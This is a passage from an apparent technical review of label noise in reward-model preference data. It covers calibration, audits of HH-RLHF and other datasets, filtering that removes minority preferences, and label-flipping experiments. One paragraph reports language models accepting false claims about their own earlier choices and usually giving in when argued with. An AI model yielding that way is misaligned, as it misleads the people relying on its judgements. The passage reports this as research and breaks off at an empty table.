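This makes it hard to evaluate a filter by calibration. A model trained on noisy labels and tested on equally noisy ones can look well calibrated. If the team then successfully filters only the training set, the better model will look overconfident. Fitting a temperature on the noisy labels would hide the improvement, because a $T$ of 2.1 turns the prediction of 0.90 back into 0.74. Cleaning the test set with the same filter doesn't solve the problem, since a filter that wrongly deletes honest disagreement would delete it from both sets. Calibration can show whether a filter helped only if the reference labels are more trustworthy than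 the training labels and did not pass through the filter.

Collecting several judgements per pair gives such a reference. *Judging with Confidence* shows that the average of $m$ annotators' votes is an unbiased estimate of the true preference rate, and that its variance is proportional to $1/m$. A precise estimate for a single pair takes many votes. At a true rate of 90%, five independent votes still leave a standard error of 13 percentage points.

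Collecting more votes reveals the average opinion, but *PEBS* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator. If half the raters prefer A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated on the pooled labels but 40 percentage points off for every rater. A filter that treats a minority's labels as errors would also change whose preferences the model is calibrated to.

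Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 compare a model's predicted probabilities with how often it picks the correct answer, rather than with how many people prefer that answer. If people choose the correct answer only 74% of the time, a model that accurately predicts their votes will look underconfident on such a benchmark. This is one reason to be cautious in interpreting Shen and colleagues' observation that ECE on RewardBench fell when they added label noise to the training data.

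### Measurements from 2026

Three studies from 2026 measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench or its successor, each for a different kind of prediction.

*RewardUQ* is the one paper that measures ordinary preference probabilities. It compares four designs that return both a score and an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The first trains 20 small scoring heads on top of a fixed language model and uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. The second trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small add-on weights that modify the language model itself. The third derives rewards from a policy trained with DPO and repeats each prediction 20 times with random parts of the network switched off. The fourth puts a Bayesian linear model on top of a fixed language model. For the ensembles, the loss includes a term that keeps scores centred on zero. Without it, the members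 can produce the same reward gaps but have different zero points, and the resulting spread in single scores looks like uncertainty.

The team started from Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion. It tuned each design on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, and discarded any setting with a validation ECE above 0.05. It chose the remaining setting that best combined many confident correct predictions with few confident errors. It then tested the models on RewardBench and repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

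On RewardBench, ECE mostly stayed below 0.10. None of the four designs was consistently best on the combined score, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the design. The designs that keep the language model fixed gained most from starting with a Skywork reward model. Small models had similar ECE to larger ones partly because their predictions clustered around 50%. When small models were confident, they tended to be slightly too confident. The team attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence.

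An ECE below 0.10 is respectable, but the team had selected these models for good calibration. A reward model tuned for accuracy alone might do worse. Still, the result shows that the standard loss can give reasonably sized reward gaps, even on a test set that differs from the training data.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, looked at reward models that others had built, namely the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question has four answers, so they needed the probability that a given answer is the best of four. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, gives it as

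$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}.$$

They pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins and computed ECE. They left out the Ties domain, where a model can also fail by giving equally good answers different scores. Models with low ECE tended to have high accuracy, and the rankings by ECE and by accuracy correlated strongly but not perfectly. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in those last two areas can make an answer entirely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely.

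Part of this correlation follows from how ECE is calculated. For pairs, if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which is 80% minus 70% in the ten-pair example. If two such models have the same average confidence, the more accurate one must therefore have the lower ECE. A similar effect probably occurs with four answers. Thies and colleagues also prove that neither calibration on the top answer nor calibration on pairs implies the other, so the finding does not transfer directly to pairs.

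The formula in the paper's appendix raises a more serious doubt, because it divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores, without taking exponentials first. For scores of −4, −8, −8 and −8, it would give the best answer 14% and each of the others 29%, while the correct formula gives the best answer 95%. The paper calls the result a Plackett-Luce probability, so this may be a notation error. If the code follows the printed formula, the ECE values mean little, because adding a constant to every score would change them.

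The largest reported improvement comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Its reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9, read from the probabilities that the language model assigns to those digits. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is the higher of the two. A further training method uses labels that mark answers as bad, normal or good, and concentrates the probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 accordingly. The paper reports these results on RewardBench for models with 32 billion parameters:

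| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, listed as Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

Accuracy rises as ECE falls, so the model did not improve its calibration just by moving its predictions toward the average. But this ECE is for the three quality levels, measured against labels verified by GPT-4o and humans. It measures whether answers rated "good" with a probability of 80% are good 80% of the time. A model cannot learn this from preference pairs alone because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes, a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability that an answer is correct. The best version also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label that the test used.

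The accuracy column is also hard to interpret. In the paper's main results on RewardBench, the two ordinal models rank in the opposite order, with the version without quality labels scoring 91.3% and the version with them 88.9%. The accuracies reported beside ECE are therefore probably shares of answers placed in the right quality level. The fall from 26.7% to 5.2% is good evidence that quality labels improve absolute ratings, but it cannot be compared with the 0.10 in *RewardUQ*, and it does not show how well the reward gaps between paired answers match people's preferences.

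## How much noise preference datasets contain, and of what kind

Published estimates of the noise in public preference datasets range from 1% to 48%. Some of that range reflects real differences between datasets, but much of it comes from how researchers measured noise. Nobody has a list of the correct labels, so every audit compares the labels with a second person's judgement, a classifier's prediction, a stronger language model's choice or a trained reward model's ranking.

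### Disagreement between people

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, write that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. They take their table of noise rates from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. At least some of these rates look like disagreement rates. For TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the range ends at 27%, and when OpenAI collected those comparisons its researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. (They agreed with the hired labellers slightly more often, 77% of the time.)

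A disagreement rate of 27% between two judges can correspond to a flip rate of 16% or to no flipped labels at all. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each judge errs independently with probability $e$. The judges disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement rate of 27% implies $e \approx 0.16$. The same rate arises without any errors if people's honest preferences split 84–16 on every pair. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

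In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had published only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers, excluding cases in which everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who judged it significantly better.

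The researchers then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and a prompt with more than one valid reading in about a fifth of both. Mistakes in the answers, which one annotator may miss and another catch, contributed in 14% and 24%.

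Multiplying these last shares by the rates of divergence gives 5% to 6% of all pairs in both datasets, a rough figure for disagreements in which somebody may have overlooked something. It misses errors that every annotator made, as well as careless clicks that leave no trace in the text. The samples were small, and the people who sorted them agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, treating all divergence as error would overstate the amount of error several times over.

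### What a classifier flags

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags likely mistakes by comparing labels with a classifier's predictions. The table lists their estimates alongside the earlier ones.

| Dataset | Content | Gao, Alon and Metzler | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | answers to multi-turn test questions | 15.0–37.0% | |
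| TL;DR | summaries of Reddit posts | 21.3–27.0% | |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two chatbots | 22.0–36.0% | |
| WebGPT | answers written with web search | 34.8% | |
| SHP | Reddit comments, compared by votes | 35.5–41.9% | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness and harmlessness | | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | ratings by a language model | | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | human ratings | | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | safety | | 1.4% |

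The right-hand column does not seem to measure wrong preferences. For HH-RLHF, the figure uses 321,600 samples, twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set, so the classifier probably judged single answers. A classifier that sees only one answer cannot compare it with the other answer in the pair. When both are good, the "rejected" label on the slightly worse one therefore looks like a mistake. The 39% would then mean that an answer's own quality only weakly predicts whether it was preferred.

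The estimates for UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF are low for a similar reason. In the experiments, the labels are ratings split into high and low (for PKU-SafeRLHF, ratings of how severe the harm is), and ratings of single answers are easier to predict from the text than the outcomes of comparisons. A consistent bias is also predictable, so if the model that rated UltraFeedback always favoured long answers, Cleanlab would flag few of the resulting labels. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat these three datasets as nearly clean, and they set the share of data their method leaves out equal to the estimated noise rate. That rule would leave out 39% of the answers in HH-RLHF.

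### HH-RLHF, checked by GPT-4 and by a reward model

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each HH-RLHF pair four times. GPT-4 agreed with the original label at least three times on 68% of the 76,256 training pairs, disagreed at least three times on 27%, and split evenly on 3%. The remaining 1.6% had a toxic chosen answer, two identical answers or an empty answer.

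The cleaned dataset drops only the even splits and this remainder, less than 5% in all. It keeps the pairs where GPT-4 disagreed with the label, presumably with the label flipped, since the paper describes the step as relabelling. If so, the cleaning flips almost six pairs for every one it deletes.

The 27% is an error rate only if GPT-4 was right each time. The prompt told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the crowdworkers had judged one or the other. The template always puts the original chosen answer first, so any bias towards the first answer would raise agreement with the labels. Four samples from one model also share its biases, so they are a poor substitute for four independent opinions. The disagreement rate also varies within the dataset. Among the test pairs that remained after cleaning, GPT-4 disagreed with the label on 24% of the basic helpfulness pairs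 but on 45% of those collected later from improved models, whose answers were probably closer in quality.

A reward model trained on the same data disagrees with about as many labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two versions of a public reward model with 435 million parameters, one trained on other datasets and one trained on HH-RLHF as well. The first agreed with 57% of the HH-RLHF labels and the second with 74%. The second version scored the rejected answer higher in the remaining 26% of pairs, despite having trained on the dataset, which the paper calls alignment resistance. Both versions disagreed with the label in 18% of all pairs, and only the second did in the other 8%.

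A perfect model would be expected to produce this result if 26% of the labels were flipped. So would a small model that cannot tell similar answers apart, and Revel and colleagues leave both explanations open. They also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs the marks favoured neither answer. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions had ranked as labelled, but on only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way.

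Two models disagreeing with one person is weaker evidence of a wrong label than it may seem, because language models learn from similar text and can favor the same kinds of answers, a possibility Revel and colleagues raise. When they reworded 1% of the dataset while trying to preserve its meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three points. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% when the chosen answer had become less positive in tone. A filter built on this reward model would therefore remove some pairs because of their tone.

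The two audits also differ on how many pairs are close. GPT-4 was undecided on 3% of pairs when it had to pick a winner, while GPT-4 Turbo was indifferent on 73% when it only filled in a checklist. The number of near-ties an audit finds depends on how fine a distinction the judge has to make.

### Which treatment fits which kind of noise

A slip is a label that the annotator would retract on a second look. Software errors can also produce wrong labels. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes annotation tools, noticed that some answers in UltraFeedback had a very negative written critique but the top overall score of 10. The processing code had apparently turned scores of 1 into 10, so developers who took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one had been training their models to prefer some of the worst answers. Argilla estimated that about 2,000 examples were affected, and built its own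 version of the dataset from the separate ratings for qualities such as honesty.

Correcting the labels was right in that case because the critiques showed what the scores should have been, and deleting them would have discarded some of the clearest contrasts in the data. The evidence is usually weaker. If 70 out of 100 suspect labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 30 errors, while deleting them all removes 30 correct labels. Flipping makes sense only when nearly every suspect label is wrong, and it adds errors when fewer than half are.

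Pairs of nearly equal answers should get a soft label, such as a 55% preference. *Two Minds Better Than One* gives an example from HH-RLHF in which two answers explain how to make pizza. The chosen answer opens by congratulating the user on an engagement and then gives proper instructions for the dough, while the rejected one is tidier but recommends buying the dough. Either label is defensible, and if a dataset contains many such pairs with opposing labels, they can be left as they are. If the two answers are identical, their reward gap is zero whatever the model's parameters, so the pair contributes nothing to the gradient and deleting it saves only computing time.

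Where people really disagree, the data should keep every vote. *Diverging Preferences* compares reward models trained on MultiPref's majority labels with models trained on all the votes. On pairs where annotators largely agreed, the majority-label models gave their preferred answer an average probability of 79%, and the all-votes models gave theirs 67%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Training on all the votes lowered these probabilities, but the models remained about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, instead of one number, were better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

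In some preference pairs, both answers are bad. *Elephant in the Room* puts 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the basic harmlessness test set in its toxic category, compared with fewer than 1% of the basic helpfulness pairs. It removes them because favouring a toxic answer may lead a language model to produce more toxic answers. That is a good reason when training makes the chosen answer itself more likely. But a reward model learns only that one answer is less bad than the other, which is useful if the label is correct. Deletion is right when the annotator had no basis for choosing, since flipping the label would only replace one arbitrary label with another. The preference label doesn't record that both answers are unacceptable, and only a separate rating of each answer can add that information.

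The hardest labels to deal with are judgements that people make up on the spot. Someone with no prior view on which of two explanations is better will still pick one when asked, and the order of the answers or the wording of the question may decide which. Choice-blindness experiments have found that people can even defend a choice they never made. Flipping such a label can't correct it, because there was no true preference to restore. A soft label near 50% describes these choices well if they are random. But if the answer order pushes everyone the same way, soft labels preserve the bias, and so does deleting the labels that disagree with the majority. That bias has to be addressed when the labels are collected, for example by randomising the order and asking some people twice.

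### Whose labels a filter deletes

Most filters flag a label when a model or a majority disagrees with it, without determining which kind of noise they have found. Either test can also flag a correct label.

*Two Minds Better Than One* measures how often high-loss labels are wrong when the errors are known. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels, then took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under a standard reward model. Of these pairs, 78% had flipped labels and 22% had their original labels, some of which may already have been wrong. The 78% depends heavily on the high flip rate. If the same shares of flipped and unflipped labels were flagged in a dataset with 10% flips, only about 37% of the flagged labels would be flips.

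The paper also splits HH-RLHF pairs by their loss during training and calls the half with higher loss "non-robust", so half the data falls in that group however many labels are wrong. In one of its examples, the chosen answer helps the user hide evidence and the rejected one declines, which looks like an error if the aim is harmlessness. In another, a first-time cat owner asks what to buy, and the annotator preferred a reply that asks a brief question over a long, rambling one. Both pairs have high loss, but the second label may be either an error or a preference for short answers.

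A majority filter systematically removes minority preferences. Suppose a fifth of annotators prefer shorter answers. The filter deletes most of their votes on pairs that differ mainly in length but few of their other votes, which makes it look as if nearly everyone prefers long answers. On safety questions, the filter may remove the views of particular groups, since earlier research cited in *Diverging Preferences* found that people's judgements of offensive language vary with their background and identity. The standard release of HelpSteer2 has already been filtered in this way. It contains about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs because its makers left out those with high disagreement.

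A team can check whether its filter removes minority preferences along with careless labels by looking at whose labels it removes. Careless annotators should disagree with the majority on all kinds of pairs, while annotators with a consistent minority preference should disagree mainly on pairs where that preference matters. This check requires each vote to be linked to an annotator, but many datasets publish only a combined label for each pair.

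## Experiments that add label errors on purpose

Researchers who flip labels at random know exactly how many errors they added, whereas an audit can only estimate how many labels are wrong. In most of these experiments, reward gaps shrink well before accuracy falls much. Reports differ on how much accuracy falls, partly because researchers describe similar drops in very different terms.

### "Noise invariance", measured from 50%

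In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of users' votes between chatbots. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers called all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

A percentage of peak accuracy makes the losses look small, because guessing already gives 50%. If a model's peak is 70%, it could forget everything and still keep 71% of that peak. A better measure is the share of the accuracy above 50% that survives. For a peak accuracy $A$, of which the model keeps a fraction $f$, that share is

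$$\frac{fA - 0.5}{A - 0.5}.$$

The paper plots its peak accuracies without stating them, so the figures in brackets below assume a peak of 70% throughout.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350M | 88.6% (60%) | 95.0% (83%) | 94.9% (82%) | 92.6% (74%) |
| TinyLlama, 1B | 90.1% (65%) | 95.4% (84%) | 95.4% (84%) | 94.4% (80%) |
| Llama 2, 7B | 78.9% (26%) | 93.3% (77%) | 94.6% (81%) | 84.9% (47%) |
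| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 92.7% (74%) | 93.6% (78%) | 92.4% (73%) | 90.7% (67%) |

On UltraFeedback and LMSYS, the models keep about three-quarters or more of what they had learned, which is a fair result for data with 30% of its labels reversed. But on HH-RLHF, Llama 2 keeps only about a quarter, and it would have kept less than half even if its peak had been 80%.

Llama 2 also did worse than the two smaller models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so size alone did not protect it. The chat version held up better on both, but it had an advantage on HH-RLHF because Meta had already fine-tuned it on part of that dataset. The table gives one figure per combination and no spread across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

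The flipped labels also appear to do more damage on HH-RLHF than the lost information would explain. By the rough conversion from the mathematics, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is about as informative as a clean dataset 16% of its size. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, is enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. Models trained on the flipped data should therefore have kept around 95% of full accuracy, but the four models kept 79% to 93%.

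On RewardBench, accuracy in the ordinary chat and safety categories barely changed until 40% of the labels were flipped. In the harder chat category and in reasoning, most of the models were too weak to show any difference, because a model that scores close to 50% with clean labels has little accuracy to lose.

### Why calibration error fell as the gaps shrank

Shen and colleagues explain the stable accuracy by the predicted probabilities, which moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels but mostly stayed on the same side of it. The probabilities approached 0.5 fastest in the models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. For HH-RLHF, the paper suggests that the labels may have been noisier to begin with. Another possible reason is that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair, so a reward model may start with narrower reward gaps.

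Expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell at the same time. For models trained on UltraFeedback, it dropped from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping labels pulls predictions towards 0.5, which lowers ECE only if they were too confident, so the original model must have been overconfident on RewardBench.

Added label errors can correct overconfidence by accident. As an invented example, suppose a reward model gives its preferred answer a 95% probability in every test pair but is right in only 75% of them. Training with 30% of the labels flipped would lower the 95% to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 68%. Suppose accuracy also falls to 72%. The last row shows temperature scaling, which divides the original reward gaps by 2.68.

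| Treatment | Predicted | Right | Reward gap | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95% | 75% | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 68% | 72% | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Original labels, then temperature scaling | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The flips improve both ECE and log loss, even though they make the model less accurate. Temperature scaling removes the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. A lower ECE after adding errors is therefore not a reason to leave errors in the data, and a higher ECE after filtering would not prove that the filter did harm.

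When Shen and colleagues flipped half of the labels, their reward models gave nearly every pair a probability of about 0.5, which is close to always predicting 0.5 and so having an ECE of zero.

### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) first tested human labelers. It recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and asked each to choose between the two answers in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one answer. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

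Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The rate is close to the 87% in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces.

The 91% is too high as an estimate of how many people adopted the wrong answer. The explanation described the substituted answer in 42 cases (21%) and the answer the participant had chosen in 69 (34.5%). In 71 cases, it was too vague to match to either. Language models did most of this sorting. The page also hid the original pair, so participants had to spot the swap from memory, but many professional annotation tools keep both answers in view.

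The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify their labels would catch few recording errors. The 91% is not a flip rate, however, because the software made the swap after the participant had chosen, and in ordinary annotation that first choice becomes the label.

The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, while Anthropic reported 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. If all disagreement came from independent errors, 63% agreement would imply that about 25% of labels are wrong, and 56.1% would imply about 33%. Wu derives a lower figure of 10% to 15% from the 63%, without explaining how. Some of the disagreement could come from real differences in preference, so none of these figures is a firm error rate.

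Language models were not reliably steadier. Wu had fifteen of them choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the objections depended on the model's written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its reasoning was still in the conversation and 51.7% when it had given only its choice. When Wu argued openly for the other answer, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. This figure matters more for chatbots than for datasets, because an automated labelling system does not argue with its judge.

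### How far accuracy and reward gaps fall

Wu then trained 56 reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. Thirty-five of the models used DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and 21 used Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu repeated each condition with several random seeds and tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

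The paper does not state the accuracy of the clean models, but DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance (50%) when half the labels were flipped, so the clean DeBERTa model must have scored about 67.4%.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Runs in which a paired test detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% | 100% |
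| 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | 100% |

The mean reward gap shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the gap and estimated that it halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa. Interpolating from the table suggests that accuracy would have dropped by only about 1.9 points at that rate, or a ninth of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Wu's abstract goes further and describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" when between a sixth and a third of labels are corrupted. That description fits when 10% of labels are flipped, but at 30% the DeBERTa model has lost a quarter of what it had learned. Calling this "virtually unchanged" has the same problem as using percentages of peak accuracy.

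Errors in the test labels also make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, true accuracy would be about 85% for the clean model and about 76% for the model trained with 30% of its labels flipped, a drop of 9 points rather than the measured 4.5.

Small changes are hard to detect with a single pair of models, but the test set is large enough to detect bigger ones. With 10% of the labels flipped, the corrupted model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but changes in both directions mostly cancelled out in the accuracy. With 30% flipped, it ranked 20% of the pairs differently. Comparisons using five seeds per condition detected even the 10% flips in all of the paper's trials. Wu points out that a development team usually has no reward model known to be clean for such a comparison. The reward gap has the same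 problem, since a team can't judge whether a mean gap of 0.5 is large or small without a reference.

Gemma's mean reward gap is estimated to halve at a flip rate of 32.6%, twice the rate for DeBERTa. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. The estimate is also hard to explain mathematically. If a model fit the noisy preference rates exactly, every gap would shrink to at most $1-2e$ times its original size, where $e$ is the flip rate, so the mean gap would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Something other than the change in preference rates must have kept Gemma's gaps wide, and wide gaps in noisy data are not necessarily well calibrated.

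The models trained on flipped labels generally became less certain, and highly confident mistakes did not become more common. The share of DeBERTa's predictions that were both correct and highly confident fell from 39% without added errors to almost zero with 50% of labels flipped.

Wu also reports that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 without added errors to 0.39 at 50% flips, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order. The Pearson correlation rises to 0.29 at 30% flips and falls back to 0.15 at 50%. The rise up to 30% is more relevant because it suggests that a reward model relies more on length as its labels get worse. At 50% flips, the labels contain no information, so any ordering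 by length must come from the model's starting point or from chance in training.

### Swapping easy pairs and hard pairs

In two further conditions, Wu flipped 30% of the labels but chose the pairs by margin. The "easy" swap flipped the pairs with the highest margins, and the "hard" swap flipped those with the lowest. The hard swap almost eliminated the mean reward gap for both architectures, while the easy swap left it largely intact. With DeBERTa, the hard swap changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs. The easy swap changed 23%, slightly more than the 20% changed by random flips at the same rate.

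Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most harm, because close calls supply much of the training signal. If so, a filter should concentrate on close pairs. But neither the paper nor its appendix defines "margin" for this selection, and the result is the opposite of what we would expect under either natural definition.

Suppose first that the margin is the absolute size of a clean reward model's gap. Labels on the closest pairs then agree with the model's ranking only about as often as chance. If 55% of them agree, flipping them all lowers agreement only slightly, to 45%. On the clearest pairs, 90% of the labels might agree, and flipping them lowers agreement to 10%, so the new model is trained mostly on the opposite ranking. Flipping the labels on the clearest pairs should therefore do much more harm.

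If the margin is signed (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's), the lowest margins are negative and belong to pairs where the clean model scores the rejected answer higher. A model with 67% accuracy on test pairs would probably do this for about a third of the training pairs, or somewhat fewer. Flipping the lowest 30% would therefore make most of those labels match the clean model's ranking. The new model's gaps should then widen, but they nearly vanished.

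The heavier gradient on close pairs does not support Wu's explanation, because a clear pair with a reversed label also gets a heavy gradient once the model ranks it correctly. An experiment by Aouad and colleagues is also evidence against Wu's explanation. Drawing labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities changed a third of them, mostly on close pairs, but the reward models still improved along nearly the same curve. The comparison is inexact because Aouad and colleagues changed at most about half of the labels in any group of close pairs, while Wu changed all of them.

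A different definition of the margin, or accidentally swapped conditions, could explain Wu's result. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stated definition, the result is weak evidence about which pairs a filter should remove.

### Best-of-N with corrupted reward models

Wu also tested whether label errors worsen the answers a system selects. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, generated 64 answers to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and a gold reward model scored the selected answers. Selection with a reward model trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and was effectively zero with 50% flipped.

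The gold model in this test is Wu's own reward model trained without added errors, so the experiment measures how closely the corrupted models agree with the uncorrupted one. The uncorrupted model was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels and already slightly favours long answers. If those labels contain a consistent bias, a corrupted model that lost the bias would score worse. An independent gold model or new human judgements would have made a stronger test.

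The result at a 50% flip rate is also largely expected, because random labels carry no information about quality and a reward model trained on them should select no better than chance. The intermediate flip rates matter more for filtering, and the decline at those rates supports the view that corrupted labels hurt selection as well as reward gaps.

Wu observes that every corrupted reward model gave higher scores as the number of answers grew, even when the gold score did not improve, and calls this an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any scoring method, since the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight, even if the scores are random. A team that judged its system by the reward model's own scores would therefore see steady progress whether or not the answers improved.

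The study has other limits, most of which Wu acknowledges. Both reward models are small by current standards, all the training data comes from one dataset, and Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Larger models and generative reward models

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters as DeBERTa. They trained it on HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each pair on seven levels from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to 3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Their reward model learns cut-off points that divide the reward gap into these levels.

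They replaced between 25% and 100% of the ratings with a random level. This is milder than flipping the same share of labels, because a random level keeps the original direction three times out of seven, reverses it three times and gives a tie once. If a tie counts as half a flip, replacing 25% of the ratings is equivalent to flipping 12.5% of them. The table also includes RM-Bench, another accuracy benchmark, which varies the style of the answers.

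| Ratings replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost on RewardBench | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 11% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 25% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 35% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 91% | 45.2% |

At 25% noise, performance matches the clean baseline on RM-Bench but is 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that it matches the baseline. Chance may explain part of the difference. In a second set of runs, they moved ratings up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference. Those models scored between 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench, and the best score came from the run in which they moved every rating. The clean and noisy models may also have trained for different lengths of time. The appendix gives five epochs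 (passes through the data) for the noise experiments, but the clean RewardBench scores are identical to those in the paper's main results, where models trained for eight.

The 8-billion-parameter model appears no more robust than DeBERTa. It lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on RewardBench at an equivalent flip rate of 25%, and DeBERTa lost about as much on HH-RLHF at 30%. However, the larger model was trained on fewer than 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, which left it far less data for averaging out random errors. Together with the 2024 Llama 2 results, this gives little support to the idea that larger reward models can tolerate label errors just because of their size.

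*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. The paper's own generative model, also called PaTaRM, writes its own criteria for each answer and then a score. In training, it produces several assessments of each answer in a pair. An assessment of the chosen answer receives a reward if its score is higher than the rejected answer's average score.

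The Bradley-Terry model's best accuracy on RewardBench fell steadily as Jian and colleagues flipped more labels, including at 10% and 20%. PaTaRM's best accuracy was higher with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with none. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise breaks up superficial patterns that the model would otherwise rely on. They did not test this explanation directly, and picking the best checkpoint from each run favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates.

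They also trained an ordinary generative model that reads both answers and names the better one. Its accuracy over time is more informative than its peak:

| Labels flipped | Before training | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
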